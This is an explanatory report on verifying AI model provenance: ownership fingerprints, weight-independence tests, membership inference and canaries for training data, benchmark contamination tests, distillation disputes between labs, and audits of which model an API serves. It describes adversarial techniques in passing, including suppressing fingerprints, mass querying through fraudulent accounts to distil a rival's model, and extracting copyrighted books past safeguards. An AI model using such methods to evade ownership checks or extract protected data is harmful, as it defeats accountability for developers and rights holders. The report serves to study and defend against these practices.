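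Marks survive ordinary fine-tuning more easily than a host's deliberate attempts to get rid of them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) examined several schemes against such attempts. In a test with 16 pairs of the kind that Nasery and colleagues plant, the host made the ownership check fail every time while reducing the model's quality by less than 5%. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't copied, though a surviving mark is still good evidence of copying. Newer designs are meant to make marks harder to suppress. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), for example, spreads the owner's identity over many natural-looking answers instead of relying on exact replies, so the owner can recover it even if some answers change.

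### Comparing the weights

Most models have no planted mark, but training leaves natural ones. A network's random starting weights influence its final weights, and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. A verifier who has both models' weights can therefore compare them directly for signs that one was copied from the other.

A copy can be hard to recognize because the same model can be written down in many ways. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so someone can rearrange them, together with their connections, without changing the model's answers. Comparing the weights number by number would then show no resemblance. HuRef (Zeng and colleagues, 2024) multiplies certain weight matrices together and compares the products, which stay the same under simple rearrangements. REEF, another method from 2024, compares internal representations by running the same texts through both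 models and recording which texts produce similar activity inside each one. If the two patterns agree closely, the models are probably related, even if they have different numbers of units.

Both methods produce a similarity score, and someone must decide how high a score is suspicious. *SELF* (2025), which proposes its own weight-based method, criticises earlier ones as either easily disrupted by changes to the weights or prone to false positives. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that weight-based methods are typically weak after merging and distillation unless designed to handle them.

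Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) replaced the score with a probability in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Because a model's starting weights are random, every order of the units in a layer was equally likely. If two developers started separately, unit 1 in the first model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 1 in the second model than to resemble that model's unit 4,000.

The test pairs up the units of the two models so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2 and so on. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle, so statisticians can calculate an exact p-value, the probability that independent models would produce a result at least this extreme. The test examines each layer separately and combines the results. Its error rate is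 exact whatever data the models learned from, and the accuser doesn't have to trust the other developer.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the same design as Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the tests identified all of them. Typical p-values for related pairs were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer's usual number format. Unrelated pairs gave values scattered between 0 and 1, as expected. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

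The test also linked Llama 2 to Miqu-70B, a model by the French company Mistral that had leaked onto the internet. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had already said that the company had retrained the model from Llama 2 and that the leaked file was a quantized copy, so in this case the test also worked on a quantized model.

The models' answers were a much worse guide to copying than their weights. Code Llama is a fine-tuned Llama 2, yet its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two models with separate origins did.

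A copier can defeat the exact test by rearranging the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that pairs up the two models' units twice, using two parts of the layer that must keep the units in the same order for the model to work, and checks whether the two pairings agree. This version also works for models of different sizes. Its results aren't mathematically guaranteed to be proper p-values, but they were distributed as proper p-values would be on the 141 unrelated pairs and were practically zero for all the related pairs. The test still linked a Llama 2 descendant to its ancestor after the researchers retrained any one of the 32 layers from scratch. It also showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

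In one experiment, the researchers trained two models with the same design on the same data, but from different random starts, and the tests correctly treated them as independent. The tests would also treat a student trained on another model's answers (distillation) as independent of that model, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately define independence that way. LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 model variants described in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), instead counts distillation as a way of deriving one model from another, alongside fine-tuning and merging. A method can therefore look better or worse depending on whether its testers count students as copies.

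### The order of the training data

If the suspect model is available only as a service, the verifier can't compare weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a natural fingerprint that shows up in the outputs. A palimpsest is a parchment that has been erased and written over but still shows faint traces of the old writing. A language model's memory of its training examples fades as training goes on, as Choi and colleagues also found, and the resulting pattern persists when somebody else fine-tunes the model.

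The owner takes a sample of its training examples, measures the probability the suspect model gives each one, and checks whether examples from later in training tend to get higher probabilities. Developers normally shuffle their data, so the probabilities from a model with a different history would correlate with the training order only by chance. This again gives an exact p-value. Some texts are easier for any model to predict, so the owner can make the test more sensitive by subtracting the probabilities that an unrelated model gives to the same texts. In the experiments, this cut the number of queries about tenfold.

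The correlation is only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. The researchers used 100,000 tokens for descendants of one group of Pythia models and 5 million for descendants of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, including some made by averaging several fine-tuned versions. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six. In the three weakest results for Pythia, the changes that obscured the copying also left the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

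The test is harder but still possible when a service returns text without probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the replies, and even one reply per question gave low p-values.

The test also found a mistake in a model's documentation. A 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, which researchers often use to study training, was supposed to have been trained on a dataset without duplicates. But its predictions matched the order of the data in the dataset with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The method can therefore check a developer's claim about its training data, provided that the order of the data in each candidate dataset is on record.

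Developers of most commercial models keep their training data secret for commercial and copyright reasons. A model's owner can run the test in private, but a court or a customer would need to see the data to check the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the training order, such as the sequence in which the model was trained on Wikipedia articles.

### False claims of ownership

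A dishonest accuser can abuse any of these methods by choosing the evidence after looking at the model. With Uchida's watermark, someone who has the weights can search for "secret" numbers that spell out any name. With question-and-answer pairs, the accuser can ask ten odd questions, write down the replies and later present them as planted, and all ten will match. In the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, an accuser could sort the training examples by the probability the suspect model assigns to them and claim that this was the training order. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) warns that natural fingerprints are especially vulnerable to this, because anyone who can query a model can derive one.

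The small probabilities in the previous sections are therefore valid only if the accuser fixed the evidence before it could see the suspect model. The usual safeguard is a dated commitment, in which the owner publishes a hash of its weights, secret pairs and training order before releasing the model. Adi and colleagues already used commitments in their scheme. A Merkle tree lets the owner later reveal a few pairs and keep the rest secret. Russinovich and Salem (2024) also use a hash function to pick the answers from a list, so that the owner can't choose answers that an unrelated model would give anyway.

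Commitments also help to show who copied from whom. Comparing weights can show that two models are related, but not which came from the other or whether both came from a third. Suppose a thief takes a model, adds its own marks and accuses the original developer of copying. The thief's copy will probably contain both sets of marks, while the version that the developer committed to earlier contains only the developer's. The training-order test can also show the direction of copying, because training done on one model after the copying leaves no trace in the other.

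An accuser could still get past a check of the dates by collecting unusual answers from a popular open model, committing to them, waiting until another company builds on that model and then accusing the company. The company's model would give matching answers because it was built on the same open model. A verifier should therefore try the questions on well-known open models and check that the accuser's own committed weights give the expected answers.

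### Two disputes over weights

In May 2024, three developers, two of them students at Stanford, released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Users soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, made by Tsinghua University and the start-up ModelBest. The MiniCPM team reported that the two models had almost the same code and structure, and that Llama3-V's weights looked like MiniCPM's with a little random noise added.

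Both models contained Meta's Llama 3, so similar weights alone did not show that one was copied from the other. Better evidence came from an ability that only the MiniCPM team had added. The team had trained its model to read characters from ancient bamboo slips, using images it had scanned and labelled itself and never published. Llama3-V could read them too, and it made the same mistakes. This ability worked like a planted mark, although the team had not intended it as one. The two Stanford students apologised and took the model down, so nobody had to prove the copying statistically.

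The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE in July 2025 did not end that way. An anonymous group called HonestAGI measured how widely the model's weights vary in each layer and compared the pattern with that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The correlation was 0.927, and the group concluded that Huawei had built its model on Qwen. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied training Pangu from another company's model. It said it had used some open-source code and followed the licences.

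A correlation of 0.927 is a raw similarity score, and it means little until we know how often separately trained models of similar design reach the same value. HonestAGI's analysis did not include an exact error rate like the one Zhu and colleagues calculate. Both companies had published their weights, so independent researchers could in principle have used a stronger test. The two sides never agreed on an answer.

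### Models trained on a rival's answers

A student model is trained on another model's outputs and doesn't inherit its weights, so the verifier has to rely on what the student learned. Similar answers are weak evidence of copying. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. Even a model whose answers identify it as ChatGPT may simply have been trained on web pages that quote ChatGPT.

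Watermarked text can leave a better trace. Some text generators use a secret key to favour certain words, too slightly for readers to notice. A student trained on enough of this text comes to favour the same words. The teacher's owner can then prompt the student for new text and count them. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander and colleagues (2024) detected such traces with a p-value below one in 100,000 when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked. But the owner must already have been watermarking the teacher's answers when they were collected, and the trace may fade if the student is trained further on other text.

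In the disputes so far, the accusers have mostly pointed to their own records of who used their services. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models, and it repeated the charge a year later in a memo to a committee of the US Congress. Liu (2026) reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that DeepSeek had not answered in public. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* that OpenAI had not explained its evidence in detail.

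In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, the accounts were identifiable because they sent very large volumes of repetitive questions focused on a few skills that are useful for training. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic allegedly moved to it within 24 hours.

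In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, it had attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, and had named seven Chinese developers in all, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The Alibaba traffic came from more than 3,500 accounts. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic treated these accounts as one operation because they all used the same prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning.

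A shared prompt is good evidence that the accounts were coordinated, and its content suggests that somebody was collecting training data. It is weaker evidence of who was behind the accounts. When OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September, it had found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts and linked a core group to Moonshot. But Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026) reports that OpenAI couldn't tell whether all the operators belonged together.

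The supplier's logs also end when the answers leave its servers, so they can't show which model, if any, was trained on them. Dates can rule out some possibilities. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that the campaign helped Moonshot build Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026. The campaign began on 1 July but peaked on the 24th and 25th, so its busiest days came too late to influence the version released on the 16th. A developer that buys answers from others may never appear in the logs. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude's answers from data vendors, according to The Free Press Journal's report on the same accusations.

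Kimi K3 had already caused a dispute between governments. *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (The News International, 2026) reports that in July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios claimed Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build the model. China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several outside researchers objected that there was no evidence for the US claim. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes a Chinese expert, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and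 the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress.

The closest thing to outside support came from the US government. Exame reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically extracted answers from American models since 2024. These agencies may have their own sources, but they are hardly neutral in a contest between American and Chinese companies. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, which covers a later round of accusations based on anonymous sources, notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would show the campaigns took place.

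An auditor trusted by both sides could get further than either side alone. The accuser would commit to its logs and show the auditor the exact answers it had given to the suspicious accounts. The accused would let the auditor search its training data for those answers. If the auditor found many of them, it could confirm the charge without publishing either side's secrets. If not, the accused would still have to prove that it had used no other data, which is harder.

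## Can people show from outside that their data was used in training?

People can show that a model was trained on their data if they hid a random mark in the data before publishing it, or if the model repeats long passages of it. Without either, a document that the developer used only once in training usually leaves too faint a trace to support an accusation. An author, a publisher or the maker of a benchmark (a set of test questions for models) normally can't see the training records and has access only to the finished model, or to a paid service that runs it.

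### Membership inference

Membership inference tests for the memorisation effect described earlier, in which a model predicts text it has trained on slightly better than other text. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that the method could work on classifiers trained by commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of the paper's datasets held hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the data is itself private information.

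The simplest test computes the model's loss on a text x of n tokens,

loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, the tester concludes that the model was trained on the text. But any model predicts a standard software licence well and an experimental poem badly, so a low loss may only mean that the text is easy.

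Stronger tests correct for this with reference models, which the tester trains in the same way as the suspect, some with the disputed item and some without it. The best-known one, LiRA (short for Likelihood Ratio Attack), estimates how the loss is distributed in each group and calculates

Λ(x) = P(observed loss | trained with x) / P(observed loss | trained without x).

A ratio far above 1 suggests that the suspect was trained on x.

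Researchers often summarise such tests by the AUC, which is the chance that a random member of the training data gets a more suspicious score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For an accusation, the more important measure is how many members the test catches when the threshold is strict enough to flag only, say, 1% of non-members.

### Why the early results looked so good

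Several early tests on language models reached a reported AUC of about 0.8. To measure this, researchers needed texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that weren't (non-members), and they sorted them by date. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, took Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from 2023 onwards as non-members. But an article about an event in 2023 contains names and facts that can't have been in an older model's training data, so the model's loss on it is high for reasons unrelated to membership. Das and colleagues later beat the best reported results on several such benchmarks with simple classifiers that didn't use the model.

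Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, removed these differences as far as they could. They used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A classifier given only the texts then scored 0.50, no better than guessing. The best two of the 18 membership tests they tried reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of these two, which was among the simplest tests, compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, scores shifted by up to 0.42.

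In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) checked whether these tests were just too weak. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA with 128 reference models for each suspect model. No author could afford this for a commercial model. Each model learned from a random half of the same pool of web text, so differences in date or style could not reveal which texts it had trained on. Under normal training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most strongly in one model, 713 were in its training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Retraining the model on the same data in a different order could also reverse the verdict on a given text.

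*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest experiment so far. The researchers repeated the last 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, using the developer's own recipe and data order. They changed only about 0.2% of the data, replacing it with documents from 7,814 pairs. The two documents in each pair were similar in source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which one was inserted. The researchers could then compare their model with the developer's released model, which was trained on the same data except for these insertions and is therefore a better reference than any real claimant will have.

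Training left a trace even when a previously unseen document was inserted only once: the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But with a threshold that flagged 1% of documents that had not been inserted, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones. A refined score raised this to 8.8%, and separate thresholds for each type of text raised it to 31.4%, though for scientific papers the figure was only 12.5%.

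Even when a test has a low false positive rate, most of the documents it flags can be ones that were not in the training data. If one candidate in 500 was in the training data, and a test flags 3.8% of the documents that were and 1% of those that were not, more than 99% of its flags will be wrong.

Repetition in the training data makes detection much easier. The test detected 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. The author of a widely copied work probably has a much better chance of showing that it was used than the author of an obscure one.

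### The false positive rate that nobody can measure

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better tests of this kind wouldn't solve the problem. To convince a judge, an author has to show that a model trained on everything except the disputed item would be unlikely to produce an equally strong test result. Finding out how often that happens would require training a number of such models, and an outsider has neither the rest of the data nor the money.

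Researchers have tried several ways to measure the error rate of tests for training data. One is to run the test on texts published after the model's training ended, but the test may then be detecting the texts' dates rather than whether the model was trained on them. Another is to compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff date. These are more alike, but the comparison doesn't measure the error rate for older works, and the stated cutoff may be wrong. The developer may also have collected that source a year earlier, in which case none of the "before" texts were in the training data.

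The third substitute is to compare the published work with drafts that the author kept private. A final version usually differs from a draft in quality, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a thought experiment. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model will still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the data still includes reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him. A test that compared the two versions of the text would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

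Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect. Most of the text they inserted came from scientific papers, and the model also got better at predicting papers it had never seen. That improvement was almost twice as large as the additional gain from training on a particular paper. An author who compares a suspect model with a reference model, even a perfectly clean one, could therefore mistake training on similar texts for training on her own. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) had already warned that the tests often flag items that closely resemble training items, and that an accused company could use this to discredit an auditor in court.

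Banaei and colleagues could measure a false positive rate only because they controlled the training run and had the twin. Their test still missed most single documents, so even an outsider who obtained such a twin could rarely prove that a particular article was used in training.

### Canaries

Zhang and colleagues' solution is for the owner to add the randomness before publication. Suppose a publisher writes a list of 1,000 random strings of the same form, picks one at random and hides it, as a "canary", in the code of a web page, where a crawler will collect it but readers won't see it. Later the publisher gets the suspect model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks the strings by loss.

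If the model was never trained on the canary, its ranking can't depend on the draw. One of the strings has to come first, and the chance that it is the one the publisher drew is 1 in 1,000. So if the canary ranks first, p = 1/1,000. More generally, if the publisher draws from N strings and makes an accusation whenever the canary is among the top k,

false positive rate ≤ k/N.

The publisher doesn't need to know how models that weren't trained on its data behave, because the probability comes entirely from its own random draw. It can also combine several canaries. If five pages carry separately drawn canaries and each ranks in the top tenth of its list, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100,000.

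The publisher should commit to the list and the draw beforehand, for the same reason that model owners commit to their fingerprints. It also has to report every canary it tests, since a publisher that plants 1,000 of them can expect one to rank first by luck. If another website copies the page with the string in it, the model may have learned the string there, so the test shows that the text got into the training data but not that the developer took it from the publisher's site.

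The more serious weakness is that a model may not remember a string it saw once. Repeating the canary on many pages helps, but also makes it easier for a developer to notice and remove, on purpose or during routine cleaning. Meeus and colleagues proposed planting canaries, which they called "copyright traps", in creative works, though Zhang and colleagues note that the proposal included no way to bound the false positive rate. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes five types of canary for authors, some of which are meant to survive paraphrasing. Its detection rates are derived from earlier studies of membership inference, so they are weak evidence of how well these canaries would work in practice.

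### Watermarked data

The owner of a dataset can also spread a watermark through its wording. A model trained on the text comes to favour the watermark's words, as the student models in the previous section did. In *Leave No TRACE* (2025), the owner has a language model rewrite the dataset using a secret key and publishes only the rewritten version. To test a suspect model, the owner counts the favoured words in its answers, but only at points where many different words would have fitted.

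Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, change less of the text. They pick random pairs of words and make small edits so that the words in each pair appear together more often, then look for these pairs in the suspect model's output. The method detected the watermark in fine-tuned models with p < 0.01, even when less than 5% of the fine-tuning text carried it.

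Fine-tuning datasets are small, so one owner's text can make up a noticeable share of the data. In pretraining, that share may be less than a thousandth of a percent. In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2025) report that their method works even for pretraining data. A language model writes several paraphrases of each text, a second model scores them, and the owner publishes one whose score is close to the original's. To test a suspect model, the owner compares the probabilities it gives the published text with those from the scoring model. The p-values for data used in training were more than nine orders of magnitude lower than for unused data. However, the owner needs the suspect model's token probabilities, while the methods for fine-tuning need only its answers.

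A model could also happen to favour the words that a particular watermark key selects. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) therefore proposes a detection test whose p-values stay valid for the specific model, texts and key in a dispute. Watermarks do not help with works already in circulation, and a novelist may not want software to rephrase her sentences to add one.

### Leaked benchmarks

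Benchmark makers can sometimes use randomness already in their data to test whether a model was trained on it. If a model has trained on the test questions, its high score may reflect memory rather than ability. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) noticed that the order of the questions in a benchmark usually doesn't matter, so a model that has never seen the file should not give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A model trained on the file may have memorised the published order along with the questions.

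In the basic version, the tester computes the probability of the whole file in its published order, then in m random orders, and calculates

p = (number of shuffled orders with a higher probability + 1) / (m + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, so very strong evidence would take an enormous number of runs. Oren and colleagues therefore split the file into, for example, 50 blocks. In each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled orders from the log probability of the published order, then test whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

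The researchers tested the method on a model with 1.4 billion parameters that they had trained on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks of about 500 to 1,500 questions. For benchmarks that appeared ten times or more in the training data, the p-values were below one in 10 billion. The three benchmarks that appeared once had p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so the test missed them. Detection became fairly reliable at about four copies.

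Oren and colleagues then tested several public models and found little sign of widespread leaks. The lowest p-value, 0.001, was for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. Across about 30 tests, there is about a 3% chance of getting at least one result this low by luck, so they did not treat it as proof. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination, at the 0.001 level, in every model it examined except the base version of Gemma.

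A low value counts as evidence of training only if the published order was arbitrary. Some files number their questions or put similar ones next to each other, and a model may assign a higher probability to such an order without having been trained on the file. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark makers to shuffle their questions before release and to say publicly that they did. The test also doesn't detect training on paraphrased questions or on the sources the questions were based on.

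### Many items at once

A publisher with thousands of articles can use dataset inference, which combines weak evidence from many items, without having to prove that any particular article was used. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), an author who suspects a developer asks a trusted arbiter to investigate. The arbiter gets the model's token probabilities and uses them to compare the author's published texts with comparable unpublished ones. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a version that needs only the model's answers, but this version fails if the developer used fewer than half of the items.

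The gain from pooling is large. With their ideal twin, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting training at the 5% significance level. They needed 14 pairs with a model that the same developer had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the public checkpoint from before the final stage. At the 5% level, the test would wrongly accuse one innocent developer in 20, which is high for a lawsuit. By the same formula, reducing that rate to one in 1,000 would take a little over 30 pairs with the twin.

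These numbers depend on the matching. When the researchers compared 13 scientific papers the model had never seen with forum posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. Zhang and colleagues' objection therefore also applies to dataset inference, unless the published texts are chosen at random. A publisher could arrange this by preparing two equally good versions of each article and flipping a coin to decide which to publish, provided that other people's quotations of the published version don't also end up in the training data.

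### Getting the text back out

If a model writes out a long passage of a book word for word, nobody needs a reference model to see that it was trained on that passage. Zhang and colleagues express the error rate of this kind of evidence as roughly

false positive rate ≲ (number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible continuations).

If each token in a 50-token passage had only two plausible options, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible passages, and the chance of producing the right one by luck would be about one in a trillion even after 1,000 prompts. This estimate assumes that all continuations are equally likely, which is false for proverbs, legal boilerplate and number sequences. The passage should therefore be long and unusual, and the prompt must not contain it.

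*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested how much 14 models had memorised of 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Each model had memorised much more of some books than others. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel and *1984*. A model could hardly learn nearly a whole novel from reviews and fan pages, though they could teach it to prefer the name Harry Potter. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models, despite safeguards meant to prevent this.

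Most training text can't be recovered this way. Hayes and colleagues tried to recover the texts that LiRA had correctly identified in one of their small models. Even the most promising text would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of recovery. They found no link between how easily a text could be identified as training data and how easily it could be extracted.

### What litigants have used

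In the best-known copyright cases of 2025 and 2026, the two sides mostly haven't disputed that the developer used the works. According to Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026), the question in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both decided in June 2025, was whether unauthorised training was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. The judge in *Bartz* found that training on the books was fair use but refused to excuse the copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites. Anthropic settled those claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and the court gave its final approval on 20 July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Testing the model could not have settled the piracy claims, because training on a pirated copy has the same effect on a model as training on a purchased one.

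During a lawsuit, a court can also order a company to hand over internal evidence. On 5 January 2026, a New York judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give news organisations and authors 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had wanted to provide only those involving the plaintiffs' works. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that the court considered the rest relevant to whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the originals. The logs are therefore evidence about the model's output and its effect on the market. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the judge had not yet ruled on fair use by 11 November.

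A model's answers don't always show that a particular work was in its training data. Some writers sued OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it could have learned to do so from the books' Wikipedia pages. In India, the news agency ANI gave the Delhi High Court ChatGPT answers that it considered substantial copies of its articles. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that most of those articles dated from August and September 2024, after the models' training data had been collected. The judge's preliminary view was that ChatGPT had found the text through live web search. ANI had told the model to reproduce articles exactly, but couldn't show one verbatim copy. The court refused a preliminary injunction and left several questions for the main proceedings.

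Extraction also matters in these cases because, if a model can write out most of a novel, plaintiffs can argue that the model itself contains a copy of the book. This is a separate legal claim from copying during training.

### When a test finds nothing

Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on ANI's content, so ANI's failure to get ChatGPT to reproduce its articles did not mean that they were absent from the training data.

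The statistical tests are no better at ruling out use. The test from Banaei and colleagues catches 3.8% of documents that were used once, with 1% false positives. If it finds nothing, a 50% probability that a developer used a certain document once falls only to 49.3%. For a paper that would have appeared eight times, the probability falls to about 18%, so a negative result is more informative for material that would have been repeated often.

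Training can also leave a trace that is too weak for a given test to detect. In the same experiment, tests without a reference model did little better than guessing, although comparison with the twin showed that training had changed the model. The trace also fades. For documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the stage, at most 21% of the initial effect remained at the end. The fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot weakened the trace less, leaving 89% of the average effect.

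## Can a customer or auditor check which model answered a request?

A customer can often tell, for less than a dollar, that a service isn't running the model it advertises, if there is a trustworthy copy to compare it with. It is harder to show that a particular answer came from a specific set of weights. For that, the verifier needs either the weights or a provider that commits to records of its work and reveals some of them on request.

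Providers have a motive to cheat. Customers pay by the token for a named model but see only text, so a provider could save money by substituting a smaller model, or the same model with its weights rounded to fewer digits. A provider may also change what customers receive without intending to cheat, by watermarking its answers, misconfiguring its software or updating a model without telling anyone.

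An auditor is concerned with more than the price, because a safety evaluation of one model doesn't apply to a service that runs another. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes proof of which version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

### Comparing two sets of answers

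A model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt, and comparing two individual answers won't reveal whether a service has substituted another model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares many answers instead. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, usually the developer's published weights, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

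Their test counts a match wherever two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. It then calculates

D = R + S − 2 × C,

where R is the average number of matches between two reference answers, S is the average between two answers from the service, and C is the average between one of each. If the service runs the reference model, all three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. Suppose instead that R and S are both 14 out of 50 positions but C is only 11. Then D is 14 + 14 − 22 = 6. To find out whether 6 is a lot, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates D. If only 1% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

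In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and watermarking, at a 5% false positive rate. It was much worse at telling a 16-bit version of a model from the 32-bit original. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

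Commercial services often return text without marking where each token ends, so the tester has to compare characters instead, which weakens the test. The test still caught every swap among 13 models, except for some within the Llama family. It distinguished Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.1 8B only 75% of the time. That kind of swap would tempt a provider, since the smaller model costs much less to run and writes in a similar way.

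### What the audits found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and her colleagues tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider) from nine companies that served Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both Meta's published full-precision weights and the common 16-bit version, so a provider that used the 16-bit version would pass. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's and several of Amazon Bedrock's. The answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But the Perplexity model's answers were also unusually similar to one another, which could come from a changed setting rather than a different model.

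The Azure, Deepinfra and Together endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together and states that none of the audited companies saw the results before publication.

Resellers look worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to closed models such as GPT-5, often to people in countries the developer doesn't serve. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They then tested 24 endpoints from three popular services with LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

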